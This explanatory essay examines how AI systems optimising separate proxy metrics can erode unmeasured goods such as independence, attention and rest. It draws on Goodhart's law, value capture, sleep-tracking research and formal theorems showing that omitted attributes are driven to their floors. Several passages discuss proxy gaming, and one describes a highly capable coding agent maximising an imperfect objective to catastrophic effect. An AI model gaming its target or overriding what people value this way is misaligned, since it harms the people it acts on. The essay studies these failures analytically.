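# Unmeasured goods when many AI systems optimise separate metrics

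## Targets, proxies and the goods that no system is scored on

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence to raise particular numbers, such as minutes watched, items per order or doses taken on time. Each system works on its own number, but several may act on the same person, and some things that person cares about, such as independence, attention and unstructured rest, are not measured by any of them. Working out what happens to these goods takes both mathematics, to show how maximising one quantity affects others, and evidence of how people fare when they use these products.

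### One morning, five systems

*The Confluence of Influence*, a self-published essay, follows an invented woman called Margaret through a Tuesday morning. It is part of The Approximate Mind, a series by Syam Adusumilli, his son Yagn and the AI model Claude, which they list as a co-author. Syam has spent decades in healthcare and policy institutions.

At 6:14 Margaret's health app shows that her blood pressure was raised overnight and suggests she discuss her medication with her cardiologist. By 6:30 her grocery service has swapped lower-sodium crackers and turkey bacon into her weekly order without being asked. The swaps earn the shop a higher margin. At 7:15 her news feed shows a story about a woman of seventy-two who had a stroke while gardening, and Margaret's heart rate, which a device is still recording, rises as she reads. At 8:00 her daughter Sarah texts to ask whether she should call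 the doctor. Sarah's own health dashboard had flagged the reading and drafted the text. By 8:30 the insurer has used the same overnight data to recalculate Margaret's risk, and she will notice the resulting higher premium nine months later.

| System | What it is scored on | Whose interests it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Health app | Blood pressure in range, medication taken, appointments kept | The health system |
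| Grocery service | Basket size, margin, customer retention | The retailer |
| News feed | Time on screen | The platform |
| Insurer's model | Accuracy of risk estimates | The insurer |
| Daughter's dashboard | Sarah's peace of mind | Sarah |

Sarah's dashboard is the exception, because software cannot measure peace of mind directly. A real product would need a proxy, perhaps the number of alerts she opens.

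Margaret appears nowhere in the right-hand column. The systems may still do her good, as the essay concedes, since the monitoring may catch something dangerous and less sodium may lengthen her life. The essay's complaint is about what none of the systems covers. Margaret is anxious, she feels that others are managing her independence instead of supporting it, and she has lost the small pride of choosing her own groceries. Her 23-year-old neighbour James has apps for finding a job, saving money and renting a flat, but none that makes room for his wish to sit on the stoop and think about nothing.

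This is a thought experiment, so it is no stronger as evidence than any other coherent story. Margaret is fictional and nobody measured her anxiety. Even in the story, she ends up cooking her usual bacon. The essay's central claim, that whatever no system optimises for tends to erode, is an assertion. The writers compare her situation with that of a patient on seven drugs, each appropriate, which together leave her dizzy and too tired to garden. The comparison is a good one, but the American drug regulator requires studies of how medicines interact, and there appears to be no experiment on the combined effect of several AI systems on one person. The writers are also unsure whether Margaret's morning differs in kind from what television and advertising already did to people.

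### What it means to optimise

Optimising means searching a set of options for the one that scores best on some quantity. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) lists the parts of an optimisation problem: variables that someone can change, an objective function that assigns a number to each setting of the variables, and constraints that rule some settings out.

One of their examples is an office water cooler. A company wants its staff to waste less time there, so it divides the day into *k* slots and assigns every employee to exactly one of them. Slot *j* has room for a fixed number of people. If *n*ⱼ people end up in slot *j*, they cause a delay cost *L*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ), and the company looks for the assignment that makes the total

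*L*₁(*n*₁) + *L*₂(*n*₂) + … + *L*ₖ(*n*ₖ)

as small as possible. (Lowering a cost and raising a score are the same operation with the sign changed.) The queue gets shorter. But colleagues who used to talk at the cooler may now come at different times, and the formula has no term for talk. Two timetables with equal queues get equal scores, even if one of them keeps every friendship in the building going and the other ends them all.

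Machine learning works the same way on a larger scale. In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza explains that a program computes an objective function for each input and picks the option with the best value, whether the options are search results or social media posts. The software does not need to understand what it counts. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) defines optimisation as requiring only some feedback that promotes increases in the quantity, through incentives, reinforcement or selection.

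A system's *target* is the quantity that its builders design or train it to raise, such as watch time or basket size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system need not satisfy the objective its developers trained it on, so "target" here refers only to what the builders set. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests the builders set the system to serve. This need not be the user. For example, Margaret uses the grocery service, but the retailer is its principal. A *shared resource* is something finite that several systems draw on, such as Margaret's money or her attention between six and half past eight.

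A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used as a target in place of what people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the everyday examples of measuring test scores when people care about education, and step counts when they care about health. Aiming at the goal itself would be better, but John and colleagues see several obstacles. Nobody can directly observe an abstract goal such as good teaching, or foresee every consequence of rewarding a given behaviour. Anyone who has to choose consistently between options must also rank them, which in practice means reducing many considerations to one scale.

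Proxies simplify in different ways. Some include the right things but give them the wrong weights. Others measure something else that people hope will rise and fall with the goal. Neth concentrates on what he calls a subset proxy, which measures only some of the features that matter. A step counter, for instance, registers one of the many things that health depends on.

An *unmeasured good* is something that matters to a person but is not part of any system's target, whether or not anyone could measure it. The name is slightly loose, because there is plenty of data on some of these goods.

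### Four problems that are easy to confuse

Complaints about metrics often run together problems that call for different repairs.

Sometimes the system does aim at the good, but measures it badly. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, and paid residents for each dead one. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead, at one cent each. John and colleagues report that tailless rats then ran about the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and that some residents began to farm rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats, and the rat population surged.

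Margaret's pulse, by contrast, is measured. A device records her heart rate to the second as it climbs during the stroke story, but the feed isn't scored on this sign of her distress. Somebody would have to add it to the feed's target, which the platform has no obvious reason to do, and a better instrument wouldn't change that.

Her pride in choosing her own food may be impossible to measure, and no sensor in the house detects it. The water cooler example shows how hard it is to include such goods even when someone tries. Nokhiz and colleagues repair the timetable by adding a term for every pair of employees, with a benefit if the two share a slot and a penalty if they do not. An office of 50 people has 1,225 pairs, and someone must assign a value to each pair's conversations. The formula works once those values are known, but it includes no method for finding them.

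The remaining case is the *externality*, economists' term for a harm or benefit that falls on third parties. Factory smoke is the standard example, since the people who breathe it neither make the product nor buy it. Governments can tax the polluter for the damage. Margaret is a party to her own grocery order, so her loss from it is not an externality in this sense. Nokhiz and colleagues use the word more widely. They count the office staff as external because the company left their goals out of its objective, even though the staff stand in the queue. On that usage, nearly every unmeasured good would be an externality, and the word would no longer separate harm to a bystander from harm to a customer. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a customer, unlike a bystander, can refuse the turkey bacon.

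Margaret's calm and her pride are both unmeasured goods, even though a device happens to record a sign of one of them. The Hanoi rat case is not an example of an unmeasured good, because the officials' target was a proxy, though a poor one, for what they cared about.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, in the context of monetary policy, that any statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities.

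The slogan covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors, so the goal turns out lower than the scores suggest.
- Extremal: pressure drives the proxy to values far outside the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal, and out there the relation may not hold.
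- Causal: the act of raising the proxy breaks its connection with the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades and nobody has learned anything more.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the metric in ways that spoil it, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did.

Not every proxy is harmful. Suppose a score is the sum of the goal and an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the goal has three times the variance of the error. By Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, cases picked for a very high score will reach about three quarters of that score on the goal. Among those cases, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, so the score becomes a poor guide to which of them is best. Demanding higher scores still brings more of the goal, however, and they call this outcome benign. They also construct a case where the errors are occasionally enormous and large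 errors go with low values of the goal. There, the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Data are needed to tell which of these cases a real metric resembles.

The market also provides a practical check. Braganza points out that a firm would not survive if its internal indicators led it to make unusable products, so its managers have reason to keep watch. But this check works only for losses that reach the principal. If Margaret enjoys her shopping less but keeps ordering, the retailer will see nothing wrong in its accounts.

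For the retailer, there may be no failure at all. The service can count margin without error, and margin may be exactly what the retailer wants. It becomes a bad proxy only when somebody uses it to measure what is good for Margaret. The same is true of the feed. Her morning could have gone the way it did without anyone cheating or any instrument being faulty.

The version of Goodhart's law that matters most here is pressure on a proxy that leaves out part of what people value. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as a goal with several causes, only some of which the metric tracks, but they do not give it its own heading. If the omitted part behaves like the random error that people had already assumed, they treat it as a worse case of the regressional variant, and otherwise as an extremal one. This classification understates how often an omitted good, unlike random error, competes with the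 target. Neth imagines a university department that sets out to maximise its publication count. At first its research gets better. But its members have limited time, so they eventually give up on significance and originality and publish many variations of the same paper. The count keeps rising while the research gets worse. How general this pattern is depends on a theorem about omitted features, and on conditions that Neth disputes.

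The natural fix is to measure more things. Braganza thinks that combining proxies almost always helps, particularly if they capture different aspects of the goal. But people may then find that another aspect has suffered and add a measure for that too, a cycle known as the "proxy treadmill". He has in mind an organisation that reads its indicators together, whereas Margaret's five targets belong to five principals and nobody sees them all together.

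This leaves two questions. The first is whether optimising a partial target harms what the target omits. The second is whether having many such systems act on one person makes things better or worse, since together they measure more of her life but draw on the same time and money.

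## What independence, attention and unstructured rest are, and whether they can be measured

"Independence" and "attention" each refer to several goods, and a product may add to one while taking from another. Anyone who worries that software erodes them therefore has to say which goods they mean. Researchers have had decent tests for some of these goods for decades. Others are hard to measure, and some people argue that scoring people on them would do harm.

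### Independence

In its plainest sense, independence is doing things without help. Clinicians measure it with scales of daily functioning. The Katz index gives a person one point for each of six tasks they do without supervision, direction or physical help: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, getting out of a bed or chair, staying continent and eating. The Lawton scale covers household tasks such as shopping, cooking, handling money and taking the right pills at the right time. Margaret, the woman in the opening thought experiment, would probably get full marks on both, but neither scale measures whether choices such as the turkey bacon were her own.

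Deciding for oneself is a separate good from doing things without help. A man who needs a carer to dress him can still decide what to wear, while a fit conscript cannot. Psychologists mostly measure this with autonomy questionnaires, in which people rate how free they feel to decide how to live, or how much pressure they feel under.

People's desires can shift to fit whatever is available. The philosopher Richard Holton explains this idea, called *adaptive preference*, in his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster's study of irrationality. A fox who cannot reach the grapes may stop wanting them, but he would still have been better off with them. Someone who has let a shop fill her basket for five years may likewise stop wanting to choose, and she will then report no loss of freedom.

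*Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an MIT working paper by Schrage, is about another capacity, that of revising one's own commitments instead of merely acting on them. Schrage imagines a finance chief reviewing seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight. If she changes one and approves the rest, her "deference rate" is 16 out of 17, or about 94%. Schrage acknowledges that this figure cannot distinguish an expert who trusts a well-tuned tool from a tired person who has stopped thinking. He also proposes measuring "commitment drift", the gap between the recorded plan and what happened. He compares such numbers to a pulse, which a doctor has to interpret, and offers no data on them. Neither measure has a right level. People abandon plans out of weakness but also because they have learned something, and the gap may be the same size in both cases.

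### Attention

Attention, discussed earlier as a resource that several systems draw on, is also a good in a person's own life. In that sense, it means both the capacity to concentrate and control over what one concentrates on.

Psychologists test sustained attention with deliberately boring tasks. In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits appear on a screen one at a time for about four minutes, and the participant presses a key for every digit except 3. Pressing at a 3 counts as a lapse. Such tests measure how well people can concentrate when an experimenter asks them to, but not whether they can get through a chapter at home with a phone on the table.

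Control is harder to pin down, but Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, have a formula for part of it. They define *attentional agency* as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. A platform puts items in an order, and the value of that order to the user is

*U* = *δ*₁*u*₁ + *δ*₂*u*₂ + *δ*₃*u*₃ + …

Here *u*ₙ is what the item in place *n* is worth to the user, and *δ*ₙ is a weight that shrinks down the list because lower items get less attention. A common choice is 1/log₂(*n* + 1), which gives weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5 for the top three places. "Pull" is the value the user gets as a fraction of the most the platform could have delivered, given the information it has about her. "Push" is the same fraction for an advertiser or anyone else who wants to be seen.

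Suppose a feed holds a friend's letter worth 10 to the user, a news item worth 4 and an advertisement worth nothing. She gets 10 + 0.63 × 4, or about 12.5, from the best order. If the platform puts the advertisement on top, she gets 0.63 × 10 + 0.5 × 4, or about 8.3. Pull is then 66%. Push is 100% if the advertiser cares only about its own advertisement.

Platforms already estimate these values to rank items, so measuring them requires no new instrument. But the estimates come from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that what people attend to can diverge from their wellbeing, for instance in addiction. The formula also does not allow an item's value to fall below zero, so it cannot represent a post that the user would have been better off without. It has no term for closing the app either, so a feed could reach 100% pull with a user who wishes she had gone to bed.

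### Unstructured rest

Unstructured rest is waking time with no set purpose, spent by someone who would not rather be busy. An example is the time James, Margaret's young neighbour, wants for sitting on the stoop and thinking about nothing. An evening of television or scrolling doesn't count, because a product supplies the next thing to look at. Nor does an empty afternoon forced on someone who is desperate for work.

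The standard instrument is the time-use diary. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers take people through the previous day one activity at a time, and an hour sitting on the stoop would be recorded as relaxing and thinking. Many European surveys divide the day into ten-minute slots. Both methods usually miss short gaps, such as two minutes staring into space at a bus stop, which may be the very gaps people fill with their phones. Diaries are also better at recording what people did than why they did it, so a stroll and a march to reach 10,000 steps are both recorded as walking.

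Phone logs record time more precisely, but they only show that the screen was off. A researcher could instead message people at random moments to ask whether they were doing anything in particular, though each message would interrupt any rest it was meant to detect.

### Four awkward cases

Someone who goes for a walk when an app prompts her does not need help walking. The decision to walk is also hers if she set up the prompt because walking makes her feel better, and would ignore it on a day when her knees hurt. The walk does not start as unstructured rest, because she goes out to get her steps. She may forget about them along the way, and the walk then becomes rest until she next checks her step count.

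A device that reminds an old man to take his pills can let him live alone when he might otherwise have to move into a care home. He gives up doing one thing by himself but still does nearly everything else unaided. The Katz index allows mechanical aids for getting out of bed but not direction from another person, and because it dates from the 1960s, it has no rule for which of these a talking pillbox is. If he wants to stay at home, the reminder also helps him live as he has decided to. Maximising what people do unaided is therefore a poor goal. Help is a loss when it takes over something a person wanted to do, or when they can't get rid of it.

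**A feed that someone chooses on reflection.** A woman thinks about what she wants to read, picks a feed that supplies it and spends two hours on it every night. Schrage gives most authority to commitments that people make after deliberation, at some distance from temptation, and are willing to check against results. By that standard, the feed respects her independence if she meant to spend two hours on it. Whether it makes her worse at concentrating is a separate, empirical question. The two hours aren't unstructured rest, but that isn't a fault in itself, since a concert isn't unstructured rest either.

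An hour of rest can be unstructured even if software schedules it. A lunch break has a fixed start time too, and the calendar entry may even protect the hour by stopping colleagues from booking meetings in it. But if the software then plays a breathing exercise, prompts the user for a rating or adds the hour to a weekly streak, the hour has a purpose and is no longer unstructured.

### Goods that disappear when someone aims at them

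The scheduled hour is a small example of a problem Elster (1983) describes in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, the second chapter of *Sour Grapes*. He argues that some states, such as spontaneity, "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". He calls it the moral fallacy of by-products to try for such a state when trying is certain to fail. The intellectual fallacy is to see that someone is spontaneous and conclude that they must have set out to be.

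Holton's preface distinguishes two reasons why trying to be in a certain state can fail. Trying to be natural fails because of what "natural" means, whereas most people can't fall asleep by trying because of how humans happen to be built. For insomniacs, the effort makes things worse. Holton places relaxing somewhere between these two cases.

Unstructured rest, as defined here, seems similar to spontaneity in that people can't achieve it by trying, because trying to have no purpose is itself a purpose. They can still arrange the conditions for it, for instance by leaving the phone in the kitchen and going outside.

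The argument doesn't apply to every good. In *Self-Management*, Bovens (2021) agrees with Aristotle that people can train themselves to be brave by doing brave things, such as walking in the woods at night. Someone who practises compassion to help more people may well succeed too, but someone who practises it because he finds a selfless character beautiful will end up thinking about himself even more. Independence in daily tasks resembles courage, since a widower can learn to cook by cooking, and concentration probably resembles it too.

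Elster's central case is also a person trying to produce a state *in himself*, whereas a system tries to produce one in somebody else. A parent can deliberately rock a baby to sleep. Similarly, a phone maker could set out to increase its customers' idle minutes, perhaps by holding back notifications, and Elster's argument does not imply that it must fail. The difficulty arises when customers see the number and try to raise it themselves, which could well happen, since many apps are built around showing people their numbers.

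### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

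He calls this *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich and subtle, or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit, usually simplified version of one of them, and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of life. She may not notice the change. In what Nguyen calls application capture, she would still say that she values health in the full sense, but in practice she judges how she is doing by her step count.

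Someone can instead use a number as a tool. She can aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether her body feels better, and drop the goal if it doesn't.

Capture is often voluntary, and people buy trackers hoping to be pushed, so its harm is not obvious. Nguyen argues that people find values that suit them by living with them and noticing how it goes. When he took up rock climbing, he chased harder and harder grades and was miserable. He then switched to looking for elegant climbs and began to come home happy. Metrics are hard to adjust in this way because institutions need them to mean the same thing everywhere, and the wearer of a tracker cannot change how it counts steps. Nguyen is undecided about whether capture violates autonomy as such, since everyone gets values partly from other people. But it clearly reduces people's capacity to revise their commitments, which is what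 Schrage means by independence.

The Fitbit story is an anecdote, but Nguyen's main case comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Applicants used to weigh the schools' different missions, but came to want the highest-ranked school they could get into. This is good evidence that a published number can change what people want. It is weaker evidence about consumer apps, because employers also read law school rankings and an applicant's career may depend on them.

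Boyd (2026), in *Should You Optimize Your Life?*, imagines a health tracker that also scores how much its wearer enjoys life. A wearer who skips a party to go for a run now also has a falling fun score to worry about. Boyd sees nothing wrong with tracking, and tracking more goods does answer the complaint that health has crowded out pleasure. But he suspects that some pleasures are no use as goals, such as the sound of onions sizzling while one cooks, an example he borrows from the writer Ian Bogost.

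### Chasing a sleep score

Sleep is the closest thing to unstructured rest for which there are clinical reports. In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) coined the title word for a perfectionistic pursuit of ideal sleep, which they saw in patients who had diagnosed themselves from tracker data. The paper describes three patients.

The proposed mechanism is much like Holton's point about insomniacs. Pham (2026), in an editorial also called *Orthosomnia*, explains that sleep depends partly on low arousal, and that monitoring sleep, intending to sleep and working at it all raise arousal. A poor score then becomes a reason to try harder. Pham thinks the useful question for a patient is whether the data inform her behaviour or have begun to govern it, which is close to Nguyen's distinction between a tool and a captured value. He also says that orthosomnia is not an established disorder.

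Later studies have more participants but don't settle the cause. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults, of whom 81% were women and half were 21 or younger. They classed 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% as cases, depending on how much worry about sleep they required. To count as a case, a person also had to own a tracker and have symptoms of insomnia, so the finding that cases slept worse than other people was more or less true by definition. More informatively, tracker users had a median score of 35 on a 50-point scale of worry about sleep, against 30 for everyone else, though this may be because worried people are more likely to buy trackers.

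Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, tested questions on 994 people in Britain and then tried the finished scale on another 473. They dropped the questions about tracking because only two of them correlated well with each other. The scale therefore measures preoccupation with sleep, and someone who has never owned a tracker can score highly. People with higher scores also tended to report more perfectionism and more effort to sleep, but these are only correlations between questionnaire answers.

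*Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* reports that runners in the 2016 London Marathon who used trackers were less satisfied with their sleep than those who didn't. They may have been trying too hard to sleep well, or the trackers, which were not very accurate at the time, may have shown poor results to people who had slept well.

Chasing a sleep score probably makes some people sleep worse, though how many is unknown. Guldbrandsen and colleagues note that research on sleep tracking has found both benefits and harms.

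### Hard to measure, or merely untargeted

Measuring something does not always harm it. An eye test, for example, does not make anyone's eyesight worse. Nguyen accepts that Fitbits seem to get people walking, and that a crude shared target for vaccination rates or carbon emissions can be well worth its drawbacks.

A numerical minimum can even protect rest. European Union law entitles most workers to eleven consecutive hours off in every twenty-four. A worker can hold her employer to that figure, which she could not do with a general right to feel rested. Nobody grades how she spends those hours, so she has no score to improve.

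Some of the goods in this section can be measured much more fully than others. The right-hand column below is conjecture based on the arguments above.

| Good | Can anyone measure it? | What might go wrong if a system scored people on it |
|---|---|---|
| Doing things unaided | Yes, with scales of daily functioning | People refuse help that they need |
| Deciding for oneself | Partly, by asking | Products learn to make people feel free |
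| Being able to revise commitments | Poorly, because the signals have no right level | People make changes for show |
| Capacity to concentrate | Yes, in short tests | People get good at the test |
| Control over what one attends to | Partly, from data that platforms already hold | Compulsive use passes for preference |
| Unstructured rest | The hours roughly, the lack of purpose only by asking | Rest becomes a task |

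Tests of daily functioning and concentration already exist, but systems don't optimise for them. A health app or a feed could start using them if its principal wanted it to. The same is mostly true of control over attention, at least within a single feed. Deciding for oneself is harder to measure, because a questionnaire will detect a sudden loss of freedom but may miss one slow enough for people to adapt to. The capacity to revise one's commitments and unstructured rest are the hardest to measure. A visible score would also be more likely to ruin unstructured rest than any of the other goods, though a system could still leave room for it without scoring anyone.

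## When optimising a partial target harms what it leaves out

A feed whose target omits Margaret's calm might not affect it. The omission does harm only if raising the target uses up something her calm also needs. In an informal remark quoted by Neth, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. Several papers have formalised this mathematically for a single system. The main dispute is over which of their assumptions are realistic.

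### A budget and a partial target

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world as a list of numbers called *attributes*. Each attribute is the amount of something a person cares about, and she always prefers more of it, other things being equal. A function *U* combines all the attributes into the overall value of the state to her. Each attribute has a lower bound, or floor.

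The attributes share a limited budget. Raising any attribute uses more of it, and the system can only reach states that fit within it. In a feed, the budget might stand for the user's attention and the space on her screen.

The system's target includes only some of the attributes. Raising an included attribute always raises the target, while changing an omitted one has no effect on it. The system moves gradually through feasible states until the target is as high as it can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route.

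In their paper, *U* is the principal's own value, which the principal can't write down in full. But the algebra doesn't depend on whose value *U* is, so *U* can also be Margaret's value while the target is her retailer's.

### Why omitted attributes end at their floors

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 is that if the state settles down to some final point, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

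1. Suppose the system has settled on the state with the highest possible target, but an omitted attribute, say the diversity of the content, is still above its floor.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The target stays the same, because it doesn't include diversity.
3. The cost falls, because cost goes up and down with every attribute. Part of the budget is now free.
4. Spend it on an attribute in the target, such as advertising revenue. Cost changes continuously, so a small enough increase will fit.
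5. The target is now higher than before, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible.

The argument does not depend on how much the person values diversity. The system would give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result may still be harmless, since the gain in the targeted attributes may be worth more to her than what she lost.

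Neth points out that the proof holds even if the targeted attributes have no value in themselves. Suppose a viewer cares only about enjoyment, which usually goes with watch time. If the two compete for the same budget, a system that fully maximises watch time will leave her with as little enjoyment as possible. Optimisation removes the correlation that made watch time look like a sensible proxy, which is one explanation of Goodhart's law.

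Step 3 is the one to check in practice. A health app can't lower anyone's blood pressure by making their flat uglier, so it would gain nothing by changing the flat. Margaret's pride in choosing her own groceries is at risk only if her choices make it harder to sell higher-margin food to her.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is their sum, and the budget requires that

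*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄² ≤ 100

so each extra unit of an attribute costs more than the last. (Squares only increase from zero upwards, so the example fits the model only if no attribute can be negative.) Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers target revenue and engagement quality. In the paper's simulation, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens for every other pair of attributes.

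The paper shows these results as graphs. The figures in the rest of this example are separate arithmetic on its formula, with every floor set at 0. If the target is the plain sum of some of the attributes, the system ends up sharing the budget equally among them:

| Attributes in the target | Final state | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| One | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Two | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
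| Three | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| Four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Whether optimisation harms anyone depends on where it starts. A system that targets the first two attributes lowers the value of a feed at (3, 3, 6, 6) from 18 to 14.1. The same system raises the value of a feed at (3, 3, 3, 3), which leaves most of the budget unused, from 12 to 14.1, even though diversity and well-being both fall from 3 to 0.

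It also matters how far the system goes. This is one possible route from (3, 3, 6, 6), on which diversity and well-being fall together:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Target | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Overall value drops below its starting level only after the system has made about nine tenths of the gain available in its target, so stopping earlier would have left this user better off than at the start. The last step loses the most value relative to what it gains, raising the target by about 0.14 and lowering overall value by almost 2 units.

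Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a different model. Under their conditions, a very capable system that maximises a fixed, imperfect objective based only on outcomes produces a result much worse than what people had before, whereas a system of suitably limited capability produces something valuable. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, and the grid would carry on as before, so serious damage requires competence. Their argument concerns systems far more capable than a recommender, so it does not predict what will happen with recommender feeds.

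### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 concerns much lower floors, and a two-attribute example from Neth makes it easier to see. Overall value is happiness, *x*, plus beauty, *y*. The budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the target is happiness alone. With both floors at 0, the system ends with a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for an overall value of about 4.25. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for an overall value of about 6.64.

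Now suppose beauty can fall to −10. By the same formula, happiness reaches 4.32 and overall value falls to about −5.7. The system has given up ten units of beauty for an extra 0.07 of happiness. Lowering the floor further would increase the loss without limit.

By Theorem 2, every partial target carries this risk of unlimited loss if and only if the problem meets a condition called *compactness*. For any level of value, the set of states within the budget that are worth at least that much, ignoring the floors, must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain loosely that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the world undesirable. The condition tends to hold when each attribute brings less and less value per unit of cost as it grows. Trades that were worthwhile at first then become bad,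 but the system keeps making them.

Neth also gives a case where giving up the omitted attribute keeps raising overall value. The budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, overall value is *x* + 2*y*, and the target is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the system gives up lets it gain a unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so the person is better off when *x* ends at its floor. If the target were *x* instead, the system would make the opposite trade and, with floors at 0, end at an overall value of 5 when 10 was possible.

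Neth finds compactness both too weak and too strong a condition to explain when partial targets do harm. It is too weak because the harm also depends on how low the floors are. The happiness and beauty example meets the condition, but a system that starts from (2, 2), with a value of 4, ends with a value of 4.25, a small gain. If the floor for beauty were −1, it would end with a value of about 3.3, a loss.

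The condition is too strong because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest level. If nothing can be worth less than 0, every feasible state is worth at least 0, and the set of feasible states extends to infinity once the floors are ignored, so it isn't compact. Suppose, for example, that an S-shaped curve maps the value *x* + *y* onto a scale from 0 to 1. Compactness now fails, but the states keep their ranking, the system ends in the same place, and the person regrets it just as much.

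This weakens the case for unlimited loss when the goods are rest and independence. A person can't have less than zero minutes of unstructured rest in a day, or choose fewer than zero of her own groceries. At worst, a system could take away all of these goods. Theorem 2 can't show how bad that would be, because that depends on what life is like without them.

### Two tests of balance

Neth replaces compactness with conditions that compare the final state with a specific benchmark. *Minimal Balance* uses the best feasible states, and holds if each of them has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Since Theorem 1 puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, the system can't end in a best state when this condition holds. In the feed example, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), so Minimal Balance holds for every partial target. Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining.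 If each attribute were a party with a claim on a fixed sum, a good settlement would not leave everyone absent from the talks with nothing.

An outcome can fall short of the best without being harmful, so *Actual Balance* compares the final state with the starting state. It requires that an omitted attribute starts above its floor and matters so much that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse for the person than the starting state. Fully optimising the target must then leave her worse off than when she started.

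The test gives the right answer for all the starting points so far. In the feed that targets revenue and quality, the best feasible state with diversity at 0 is worth 17.3. The starting point (3, 3, 6, 6), worth 18, passes the test and leads to a loss, while (3, 3, 3, 3), worth 12, fails it and leads to a gain. In the happiness and beauty example, no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. Starting at (3, 3), worth 6, passes the test and leads to a loss, while starting at (2, 2), worth 4, fails it and leads to a gain.

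Passing the test guarantees that full optimisation does harm, but when a target omits several attributes, failing it does not guarantee safety. A feed at (2, 2, 6, 6) is worth 16, so it fails the test, yet full optimisation still lowers its value to 14.1 because the system drives both well-being and diversity to 0.

Actual Balance has the practical advantage of requiring only a ranking of states, not a scale of how good they are. Neth thinks it plausible because the world is already fairly well rounded, and there may be reasons for how things are that nobody has measured. This seems right for independence as a whole, since few people would trade all of theirs for any improvement in the things an app can count. It is less convincing for a single small pleasure, such as choosing the crackers. It also fails for people who badly lack what the target measures. A man with dangerously high blood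 pressure may be better off even if his health app takes up every idle quarter of an hour.

Neth also defines two measures of the value lost by optimising a partial target. *Ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall from the best state, which is 5.9 in the two-attribute feed (20 minus 14.1). *Actual proxy loss* is the fall from the starting point, which is 3.9 for the feed that began at 18 and −2.1 (a gain) for the one that began at 12. If identifying and targeting everything that matters would use up more than 5.9 units of value, the partial target is the better choice.

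### When the target includes everything but weighs it wrongly

Adding the missing attributes to the target with the wrong weights doesn't remove the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which are targets that rise with every attribute a person cares about but trade one attribute for another at different rates than she would.

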